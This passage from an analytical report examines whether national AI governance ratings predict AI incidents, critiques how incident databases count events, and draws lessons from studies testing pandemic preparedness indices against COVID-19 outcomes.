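Niu attributes the negative coefficient to capable administrations handling their failures internally. Someone complains through an online portal, an official or a program deals with the file, and the problem never reaches a newspaper or a member of parliament. The coefficient could also mean that these administrations make fewer harmful mistakes, or correct them before anyone gets hurt. Niu accepts that the data cannot settle the matter, because a state that conceals its failures and a state that has none would both have no recorded incidents.

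Niu cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt, both from countries with very high e-government scores, to show that concealment is possible. The Dutch scandal and the later DUO case fit this explanation well because both took years to reach the public. Robodebt fits poorly because the Australian press exposed the false debts early and the government continued the scheme anyway.

These cases show that failures can stay hidden in a highly digital state. Niu's explanation also requires that they stay hidden more often there than in a less digital one. An audit of randomly chosen decisions could separate the two explanations by showing whether countries with clean records make few errors or make many that go unrecorded.

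The third row of the table shows almost no relation between online services and incidents per head. Niu concludes partly from this that digital capacity affects whether failures surface, but not how many there are once they do. However, the model behind that row covers all 80 country-years, including those with no recorded incident, so it doesn't isolate the years in which failures had surfaced.

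### Talent and rules in 62 countries

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *AI literacy for safe deployment*, used a much larger sample, covering 62 countries from 2014 to 2024. They took incident counts from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and scores from the Global AI Index, a rating by the British news company Tortoise. One part of the index measures AI talent, which they treat as a country's AI literacy. Another part, the operating environment, reflects the institutions and rules that support responsible use of AI, so it is the nearest thing to a governance rating in either study.

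The study used a negative binomial model, a standard choice for counts when a few countries have hundreds of incidents and most have only a handful. It also used correlated random effects, which add each country's average scores over the period to the model. This helps separate what happens when a country changes from lasting differences between countries.

Countries with more AI talent had more reported incidents, but the link was significantly weaker where the operating environment was more mature. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In such a model, one step up in talent multiplies the expected number of incidents by

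e^(b + d × G)

where G is the maturity of the operating environment, b is positive and d is negative. With invented values of 0.5 for b and −0.3 for d, a country that starts with 100 incidents would go to about 165 when G is 0, to 122 when G is 1, and to 90 when G is 2.

Park and colleagues conclude that good rules reduce the risk that comes with a growing AI workforce, and that governments should therefore invest in both. They may be right, but they also suggest that countries with more AI talent have more incidents because they use more AI and are better at recording what goes wrong. If better recording can raise the count, a mature operating environment could lower it by changing what gets reported, as Niu suspects online government does. Park and colleagues need further evidence to treat the count as a measure of reporting when they explain the talent result and as a measure of harm when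 they explain the rules result.

Niu found fewer recorded failures as online services improved, while Park and colleagues found more where AI talent was higher. These findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different national traits and use incidents from different databases.

### What goes into an incident count

Both databases have grown fast. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. The AI Incident Database is much smaller but roughly doubled between August 2024, when it had 721 incidents, and the end of April 2026, when its incident numbering reached 1,470.

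Much of the growth in reported AI incidents follows the growth of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but their rate relative to all AI-related events is stable. The monitor's own page states that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. The share of coverage grew for some themes, rose and fell for others, and shrank for the rest. A theme's share can shrink because journalists have turned to other topics, even if the theme is no less harmful.

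The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how an event gets into the count:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
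3. Another model reads three articles about the event and fills in the details, including the country where it occurred.
4. The software checks the new entry against similar ones and merges those that match.

The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that leads to hearings, court cases and an inquiry may therefore produce more entries than one the authorities ignore. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 to replace older machine learning techniques, and it is still reclassifying the earlier entries. Park and colleagues studied a period that falls almost entirely before the change.

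Some entries from 4 and 5 December 2026 show how loosely the count tracks harm:

| Event | Country | Entered as |
|---|---|---|
| Bank staff and police stop a romance scam that used AI-made photos, and the victim loses nothing | Taiwan | Incident |
| The securities regulator issues rules on insider trading that cover AI models | China | Incident |
| The head of the intelligence service MI6 warns of AI risks at a conference in Doha | United Kingdom | Hazard |
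| Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI | United States | Hazard |
| Bitcoin falls below $50,000 on fears that AI will break its encryption | United States | Hazard, entered twice |

In the first two events, a good response added to the country's total. The Taiwanese entry fits the OECD's definition of an incident only loosely, because that definition requires actual harm. Park and colleagues counted hazards together with incidents, so warnings by public figures can also raise a country's total.

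The country totals also depend on which news the compilers read. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public and that media reports probably capture a small subset. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 109 records added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. Atherton, who works on the database, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases that earlier searches had missed. The search added four records for Croatia, all of doctored videos of public figures from 2023 and 2024. The incidents were not new, but in a design like Niu's the added records could turn a year without incidents into a year with one.

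A result in Niu's appendix may reflect the same problem. Coordinated market economies were 30 percentage points less likely than liberal ones to have a recorded incident in a given year, after controlling for population, income and urbanisation. The countries usually classified as liberal market economies are the English-speaking ones. The gap could reflect how companies behave under the two systems, but a database that draws heavily on English-language news would also produce it. Larger countries were also more likely to have a recorded incident, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling of population.

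Journalists' interests also affect the totals. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for harm to workers. The OECD monitor returned 600 entries for the United States over 19 months. Ledford found only 57 labour-related incidents in the whole AI Incident Database, partly because he excluded harm that had not yet happened. Entertainment was prominent among the OECD entries, and Ledford notes that the press covered the Hollywood strikes more heavily than other workplaces. A country with a large film industry might therefore collect more entries than one where software sets warehouse workers' shifts.

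### How better reporting can look like worse conduct

An invented example shows how far a count can mislead. Two countries have the same population and use AI to the same extent.

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents in a year | 200 | 400 |
| Share that journalists report | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 40 |
| Incidents in which victims get a remedy | 120 | 40 |

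Country P has half as many incidents as Country Q and helps the victims in 60% of them, compared with 10% in Q. But the database would make Q look two and a half times safer.

Suppose that Q passes a law that makes public bodies disclose their AI failures. The share of incidents that journalists report rises to 40%, and the publicity makes agencies more careful, so actual incidents fall by a quarter to 300. The database now contains 120 incidents, three times as many as before. Q's rating would probably rise too, because ratings count laws. A researcher would then find that a better rating went with more recorded incidents, even though harm had fallen.

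The same arithmetic applies to any study of this kind, because

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

If better governance cuts actual incidents by 20% but raises the share reported by half, the recorded number rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The recorded number falls by 20% if governance cuts actual incidents by 20% and the share reported stays the same, but also if governance prevents nothing and a fifth fewer incidents are reported. A regression on recorded incidents estimates only the combined effect on incidents and reporting, so the sign of the coefficient can't show whether governance reduces incidents.

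Controls only partly help. A model can adjust for population and income, and country fixed effects remove whatever is constant within a country, such as a long tradition of press freedom. They do not remove changes over time, such as a newspaper closing its investigative desk or an editor deciding to search Croatian websites.

Even a perfect count would measure only how often AI harms people in a country, not the state's response (the last row of the first table). Neither Niu nor Park and colleagues measured that response. In their data, an incident counts the same whether the victims get their money back in a month or never.

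### Arrangements for responding in 24 countries

A more recent assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), directly covers preparations for incidents. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Yi Zeng, whose team also produces the AGILE Index, was one of the project's leaders. The researchers examined 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, using 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

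| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds |
| Incident response, recovery and review | Around 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises with other countries | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |

Even on paper, countries are thus better at monitoring for problems than at responding to them. The figures probably overstate how prepared countries are in general, because more than half of the sample is high-income countries, which were better prepared overall.

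The rules for the tiers are stricter than in most ratings because passing a law does not count as carrying it out. To reach the second-highest tier on incident reporting, a country needs a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published records of real cases. The requirements for incident response are lower, since a country can reach the same tier with an emergency plan that covers AI, rules for coordination between agencies and one practice exercise, without having handled a real incident. None of the 130 facts covers how quickly the authorities acted or whether victims received compensation.

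In this assessment, the researchers recorded a "no" when they found no evidence of an arrangement, so a government that publishes little may look less prepared than it is. An open country therefore tends to score higher on readiness, and it also tends to record more incidents. Comparing readiness scores with incident counts would show a link between good preparation and frequent harm even if neither affected the other.

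The assessment also gives credit for past responses. It records whether an authority has suspended or restricted an AI system since 2024, which seems to cover Indonesia's block of Grok and Italy's ban on DeepSeek. Using the results to predict those decisions would be circular. The evidence runs to 31 August 2026, so a fair test would have to use later incidents. The researchers chose not to combine the indicators into country scores or a ranking, and the sample leaves out Ireland, the Netherlands, Serbia and Slovakia.

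### Legal duties in 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched AI incidents for signs that accountability rules had worked. They narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the news reports for keywords that indicated compliance with nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

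Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence in 77.1% of the incidents of the continued monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale. Of the incidents serious enough to need an official report, 82.9% showed no sign of one. In 92.2% of the cases relevant to the GDPR, there was too little public evidence to judge compliance. Missing evidence in a news article is weak evidence that a procedure was missing, since journalists seldom mention a company's monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues also warn that their coding is no substitute for a legal finding.

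The word "non-compliant" is also misleading for many of these cases. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody could have broken it in 2020, and the NIST framework is voluntary. The results are better read as measuring how often the practices that the Act and the framework call for were visible when something went wrong.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Organisations complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of those 24 cases, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders such as journalists, users or researchers found. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that problems solved internally rarely reach the database. How an incident came to light was also part of the evidence for compliance with that rule, so some of the gap would appear whatever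 the organisations had done.

Outsiders found 95% of the incidents, which is consistent with what happened in the Netherlands and Australia. However, a database built from public reports would give a high figure in any case. The finding suggests that a country's press, courts and campaign groups matter at least as much as the monitoring duties in its laws.

In 57.5% of the incidents Mumtaz and colleagues studied, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. This result comes close to measuring whether the harm stopped, but the study does not separate withdrawals that a regulator ordered from those that a company chose, and it does not compare the results with any country's rating. It also excludes deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, so its figures do not cover incidents like the sexual images made with Grok or the faked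 election recordings.

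## Pandemic preparedness ratings tested by COVID-19

Nobody has yet tested an AI rating against a well-measured outcome across many countries. Epidemiologists have tested pandemic preparedness ratings this way, because COVID-19 reached almost every country within months of the best-known rating's publication. At first, highly rated countries seemed to do worse than others. Later studies with better outcome measures found no link or a modest benefit.

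The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They released it on 24 October 2019, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The average score was 40.2. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan ten weeks after the index's release.

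### The first results

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 OECD countries using data from 15 May 2020. It ranked them on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The rank correlation with the GHS Index was −0.41, so better-rated countries tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands, which the index placed third in the world, last. New Zealand, which the index placed 35th in the world, came first.

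The study's recovery figures are plainly unreliable. They put the recovery rate at 0.45% in Britain and 124% in New Zealand, probably because countries recorded recoveries differently or hardly at all. But leaving them out would not improve the top-rated countries' results, because Sweden, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Spain would still have the five worst totals on the other three measures.

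Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the scores against two outcomes. The first was how soon a country found its first case, up to 20 February 2020. Countries with higher scores found theirs somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.32), but the risk of importing the virus, estimated from flights out of China, was a much better predictor (−0.61).

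The second outcome, deaths per million people, was also higher in countries with higher index scores (a correlation of 0.31), but the link disappeared once Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries. Age mattered far more, with each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over associated with 10% more deaths by 1 July. At that rate, a country where 20% of people are 65 or over would have about 2.6 times the death rate of a similar country where 10% are.

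The pattern continued after the first wave. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found a positive correlation of 0.35 between preparedness scores and death rates on 19 October 2020.

Whether countries with higher preparedness scores had higher or lower COVID-19 death rates depended heavily on when researchers counted the deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates in the major EU countries and Britain was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Part of the reason may be that the virus reached some countries sooner than others. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the index's apparent failure to the epidemic starting earlier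 in highly rated countries, their older populations and the misclassification of deaths.

### Trust in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to remove such distortions before testing the ratings. They covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and separated two outcomes, infections per head and deaths per infection, because a country can be good at preventing infection and bad at treating it, or the reverse. Their analysis had two main steps:

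1. They took estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute that corrects for unreported cases and deaths. They then adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude, population density and income, and deaths per infection for age, body weight, smoking and other risks.
2. They tested 28 national characteristics against the adjusted outcomes, one at a time. These included the GHS Index, WHO's own evaluations of preparedness, health spending, corruption and trust.

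Neither preparedness rating had a meaningful association with either outcome, nor did their components. Higher trust in other people and in government was associated with fewer infections. In the surveys that Bollyky and colleagues used, trust in other people is the share of respondents who say that most people can be trusted. If the link is causal, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, and about 13% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. Trust had no clear link with deaths per infection, and age alone explained 47% of the differences between countries in that outcome.

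A plausible explanation is that people are more likely to follow distancing and vaccination rules if they trust the government and expect others to comply. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, and found little evidence that authoritarian governments did better.

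The 40% figure is a rough guide at best. Trust in other people is low where inequality and corruption are high, and either could be the real cause. Some of the surveys were done as late as 2021, so a government that handled the pandemic well may have earned some of the trust that seems to explain its success. The factors in the first step left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

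### Excess deaths and age

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result for the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They studied 183 countries using excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. This measure doesn't depend on whether a country tested the people who died.

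They then adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

In an invented example, two countries each have a million people and 3,400 excess deaths. The American death rate is 1 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 for everyone else.

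| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 800 | 950 |
| Expected deaths at 65 and over | 3,000 | 750 |
| All expected deaths | 3,800 | 1,700 |
| Excess deaths | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 2.00 |

The two countries lost the same share of their people, but the younger country did more than twice as badly for its age structure.

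Ledesma and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between the index and excess death rates before adjusting for age. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-rated countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. This link remained after adjusting for income. The worldwide average for the age-adjusted death ratio was 1.79, and each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

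The six categories of the index did not predict the ratio equally well:

| Category | Correlation with the adjusted death ratio |
|---|---|
| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 |
| International norms | −0.21 |

The risk environment category is the least specific to pandemics, since it covers matters such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.23 for having a national health emergency plan and −0.12 for practising such plans. However, Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link for either government effectiveness or the risk environment category.

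Both teams used IHME's death estimates, so undercounting can't explain why they disagree. But they measured different outcomes. A rating associated with slightly fewer infections and slightly fewer deaths per infection might show no clear link with either, but a visible link with total deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more national characteristics.

A more serious weakness of the protective result is that the association with the overall index disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's death estimates with those of WHO or The Economist. The three sets differ most where death registration is poor. In countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite a Zambian study of people who had died that found ten times as many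 COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. They may be right, but then much of the evidence for the index comes from modelled deaths in countries with poor death registration. If IHME's model estimates those deaths from national characteristics that the index also measures, the model itself produces part of the association.

Three members of the team worked for NTI, which co-produces the index. The team's main analysis used the 2021 edition, which came out too late to be a prediction, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

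### What testing did to the count

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that a country with a 10% higher preparedness score reported an 11% larger share of its COVID-19 deaths, based on IHME's estimates of the true number. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If two countries at those averages had the same true death rate, the richer one would appear to have a death rate more than eight times as high.

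They then showed how the result changed with each correction, using deaths in the first 300 days of each country's epidemic. A 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths per head. After correction for undercounting, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after adjustment for age, with 10% fewer. The last figure is only just distinguishable from zero, and it again relies on IHME's estimates.

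### Comparing countries at similar levels of development

The newest of these studies, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), uses recorded deaths instead of modelled ones. It includes only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024 and measures how far actual deaths exceeded a projection of the 2015–2019 trend.

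Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was unclear afterwards. When Jang and colleagues analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths in the worst years, which accounts for much of the overall pattern. Links are harder to detect in smaller groups, so the index may still have some value among similar countries, though it would have to be modest.

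The same doubt applies to evidence from before the pandemic. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public health publisher, found that the share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each additional ten points on the 2019 index. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, which covers 96 countries, shows that WHO's scores also predicted deaths from other infectious diseases better than deaths from COVID-19. Ordinary infections kill fewer people in countries with clean water and clinics, which depend mostly on wealth.

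### Capacity that governments did not use

Better data explain why the index looked so bad in the first results, but not why the United States did poorly despite having the highest score. In the 2023 study, 40 of the 57 high-income countries did better than the United States, even when measured by excess deaths adjusted for age.

The index itself contained some of the warning signs. GHS Index's *United States* gives the country 100 for emergency planning and 0 for exercising its plans. As with the AI ratings, the average, 83.5, does not show the zero. NTI's *Risky Business*, the publisher's reply to critics during the pandemic, stressed that the top score did not mean the country was fully prepared. That is a fair answer to anyone who read the score as a promise of safety, but it does not explain why countries with far lower scores did better.

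Baum and colleagues attribute much of the gap to politics. The United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political intervention kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying their expertise. Britain's politicians and civil servants were busy with Brexit. New Zealand, with a middling score, had a prime minister who communicated clearly and followed the evidence. It was also an island that could close its borders, so leadership wasn't the only reason it did well.

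Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, accept that the ratings largely miss leadership and trust, but defend them as a way to find gaps that a country can fill. Laboratories and trained staff are necessary for a good response, even if they don't guarantee one. Countries can hold each other accountable for building laboratories, but hardly for electing competent leaders. This is a good defence of the ratings as checklists, but it doesn't support using the ranks to forecast which country will cope best.

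National leadership can't be the whole explanation, because similar tests within the United States, where every state had the same president, also gave unstable results. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two ratings of American states with deaths from March to December 2020. In the first of three periods, states that scored better on either rating had more reported deaths. In the second, better scores on one of the ratings were associated with lower excess deaths. The timing of the outbreaks and the way states counted deaths probably mattered too.

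### What carries over to AI ratings

Researchers could run all these tests because one virus struck nearly every country within a few months and caused deaths that officials could count. Most AI incidents, by contrast, affect few countries at once, and nobody can combine harms as different as a sexual deepfake, a false welfare debt and a leaked address into one national total.

The small number of countries compared would alone make an effect hard to detect. If the true correlation between a rating and an outcome is −0.39, as in the 2023 study, a researcher needs about 50 countries for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The comparison of responses to Grok had between seven and ten. A modest benefit from good AI governance could therefore exist without showing up in any of the cases so far.

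AI also lacks an equivalent of excess deaths. Registrars record deaths whether or not anyone suspects COVID-19, so the total gives researchers a check on the official COVID-19 count. No office records every wrong automated decision, and AI incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. The Zambian study is a precedent for auditing randomly chosen decisions instead of waiting for reports. This would work for welfare systems, where a correct answer exists, but not for deepfakes, because nobody has a list of all the images to sample from.

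Any comparison of incident counts would also have to adjust for exposure, much as the pandemic studies adjusted for age.

AI incidents are easier to study than pandemics in one respect, because the date of a regulator's order and the number of victims who got their money back are direct records of the response. A pandemic death rate depends on a country's geography, age structure and luck as well as what its government did, and researchers have spent years trying to separate these factors.

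The finding about trust may not apply to AI incidents. Trust plausibly mattered in the pandemic because millions of people had to change their behaviour, whereas only the company has to comply with an order to remove a function from a chatbot. Trust might still affect whether victims complain, which matters in a country like Serbia, where few people appealed when they lost benefits.

The risk environment results are more relevant. In the 2023 study, general government effectiveness predicted age-adjusted deaths better than emergency plans did, and plans are closer to what AI ratings mostly count. A test of an AI rating should therefore compare it with an ordinary measure of government effectiveness as well as with national income. If the government effectiveness measure predicts responses equally well, the AI indicators add nothing to the forecast.

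## What the ratings measure

Readers can check what a country must do to score well on a rating without waiting for more incidents, much as the pandemic researchers examined their index category by category. This is harder with the AI ratings because their makers disagree about which countries are doing well.

### How far the ratings agree

Levy Yeyati compared the Oxford and IMF indexes with three others: Tortoise's ranking of national AI industries, Stanford's "vibrancy" scores, which reward research papers and notable models, and an OECD measure of how digital a society is. The average correlation across the ten pairs was 0.47. When he added the AGILE Index and the Responsible AI index, the average across all 21 pairs fell to 0.33.

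| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| Oxford and AGILE | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and the OECD's digital measure | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI index and Stanford | −0.44 |

Agreement is weakest for AGILE and the Responsible AI index, the two ratings designed to measure governance. The 10 pairs that include neither rating average 0.47, and all 21 pairs average 0.33, so the 11 pairs that include at least one of them average only about 0.2. Without the two AGILE figures in the table, the other nine average about 0.1.

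The Oxford and IMF indexes match closely, but hardly any of the IMF's indicators concern AI. The older editions of the Oxford index therefore can't have added much about AI to what general measures of development already showed.

Levy Yeyati accepts that some of the disagreement comes from the ratings covering different countries and years. Stanford's rating, for example, covers only 36 countries, so the −0.44 comes from a small and unusual group. He also lists differences in scale, but these can't be a cause because Pearson's r doesn't depend on the scores' units. The ratings disagree even where they cover the same subject. Six of the seven include scores for innovation and research, which have an average correlation of 0.58.

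Levy Yeyati worked with older editions, including the Oxford index of 2023 and the first Responsible AI index. The peer-reviewed version of his paper, published in March 2026, gives the same range of 33% to 47%. The newest editions do not agree much better. The top ten countries on the 2025 Oxford index, in order and with their ranks on the 2026 Responsible AI index in parentheses, are the United States (27th), France (4th), the United Kingdom (7th), the Netherlands (5th), South Korea (37th), Germany (6th), Singapore (40th), China (42nd), Australia (23rd) and Norway (1st). When these ten are re-ranked from 1 to 10 on the second index, the squared rank differences add up to 152, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 912/990, or 0.08. Looking only at the top of one list weakens any correlation, so the figure for all countries would be higher. Still, comparing the two lists would not help a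 government choose which of the top ten to copy.

Both ratings also score AI policy separately, and some countries do well on one of these scores and badly on the other:

| Country | Oxford rank | Oxford score for Policy Capacity | Responsible AI rank | Responsible AI score for AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 96.00 | 37 | 42.45 |
| Singapore | 7 | 85.00 | 40 | 36.76 |
| China | 8 | 92.50 | 42 | 50.90 |
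| Latvia | 51 | 72.50 | 9 | 64.43 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 119 | 16.00 | 31 | 54.75 |

Much of Kyrgyzstan's higher rank comes from a Digital Code passed in 2025. According to Adams and colleagues, the Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court, and it requires risk assessments for AI systems. Oxford's Policy Capacity gives no points for a right of appeal. Adams and colleagues also give binding rules more points, while Iida and colleagues try not to favour any style of regulation and accept that voluntary programmes can serve the same goals as laws.

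Ireland is the most confusing case because it gets high marks for governance on the other two ratings, but Zeng and colleagues class it as a "Governance Shortfaller", a country whose AI industry has outgrown its rules. After the fake video of Catherine Connolly, an Irish voter could have cited one rating to argue that the government was prepared and another to argue that it wasn't.

### Rank changes without reform

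China rose from 23rd to 8th on the Oxford index in the year that Oxford Insights replaced its method and began measuring more than public services. The broader scope probably helped. China scored 49.02 on Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to what earlier editions measured, which is below Rwanda's 53.62. It scored between 74 and 93 on the other five pillars.

Iida and colleagues explain the rise differently. They attribute it to growing evidence of Chinese strength, such as research output in 2024 that matched that of the United States, Britain and the EU combined. They think China's true rank is probably even higher because its government discloses so little. They may be right, but the country, the question and the available evidence all changed at once, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes unless Oxford Insights recalculates the 2024 ranks with the new method.

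The list of countries changed too. According to *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights left out seven countries in 2024 for lack of data. In 2025 it ranked all seven, from Monaco at 105th to Dominica at 174th. Adding them would have pushed a country ranked below Dominica down seven places even if no government had changed what it did.

Some changes in the ratings were due to errors. Oxford Insights corrected its index in January 2026, saying only that the December report "included incorrect scores and rankings". The correction changed the ranks of 13 of the 17 Asian countries whose December ranks Cruz had listed.

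| Country | Rank in December 2025 | Rank in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 57 | 45 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Mongolia | 100 | 94 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |

Viet Nam gained 12 places in a few weeks, nearly as many as Ukraine or Egypt had announced gaining in a year. The corrected report still gives the Philippines' rise as seven places, which was based on its withdrawn rank. Based on its corrected rank, the Philippines rose 13 places.

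### Points for plans

On Oxford's Policy Capacity rating, Iran scores 84.50, the same as Germany, and Switzerland scores 39.00, the same as Libya. These scores are reasonable as a measure of how far a government has committed itself to a national AI plan, since a rich and well-run country may see no need for one, but they would be a very poor guide to which country would treat the victim of a faulty AI system better.

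The Responsible AI index has a similar weakness in a subtler form. Adams and colleagues credit EU member states with EU law on ten of its 17 AI policy indicators, accepting the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR as binding frameworks. Because each dimension gives AI policy 12 of the 100 points, it is possible to work out how many points EU law can affect:

| Dimension | AI policy indicators | Indicators covered by EU law | Points these can earn |
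|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and Diversity | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Labour and Skills | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Trust and Safety | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| AI Use in Public Service | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | 33 |

No member state gets all 33 points just for belonging to the EU, because the scores also depend on what the national government has done to carry out the rules. The effect of membership is still easy to see. EU law covers every policy indicator in Trust and Safety and none in AI Use in Public Service. Slovakia scores 69.96 on the first and 27.37 on the second, Croatia 69.42 and 22.19, and Lithuania 75.36 and 28.28. The lower figures better reflect what these governments have done themselves.

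Crediting countries for EU law is defensible, since it binds companies in Lithuania as much as in Germany. But a country's rating can then rise without any action by its own parliament or regulator. The AI Act produced 51 of the 76 new binding protections that Adams and colleagues have recorded since their first edition, and most of the countries that gained did not need to pass a law. Whether victims benefit depends on who enforces the rules, and Italy's fine against OpenAI failed on that question.

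### The implementation gap

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in developing countries. Even these figures are generous, because a single government initiative on the topic is enough to count. The 691 activities they recorded, in 104 countries, were mostly of the easier kind:

| Type of implementation activity | Countries with at least one |
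|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 22 |
| Advisory processes that include outside groups | 16 |

A country that runs a workshop on transparency and one that sets up a regulator with the power to inspect algorithms both count as having implemented something. (Elsewhere in the same report, the number of countries with oversight bodies is 29 and the number with monitoring is 25, so the last digit of any of these counts deserves little trust.)

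The gap between frameworks and action is wide on the topics that matter most after an incident. Of the 135 countries, 58 have a framework on redress, but only 33 have taken any initiative on it, and none of those 33 is in South or Central America. Only 24 countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. By contrast, 106 countries have done something about AI literacy. Governments find it easier to teach people about AI than to give them a way to challenge it, and an index that averages the two partly hides this difference.

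The first edition by Adams and colleagues looked only at whether a framework existed and whether it was binding. They deserve credit for adding budgets, monitoring and the bodies responsible for carrying out the rules in the second edition, since these matter to readers interested in how countries respond to incidents. The ratings do not yet measure whether people who complained got an answer.

### The penalty for misuse

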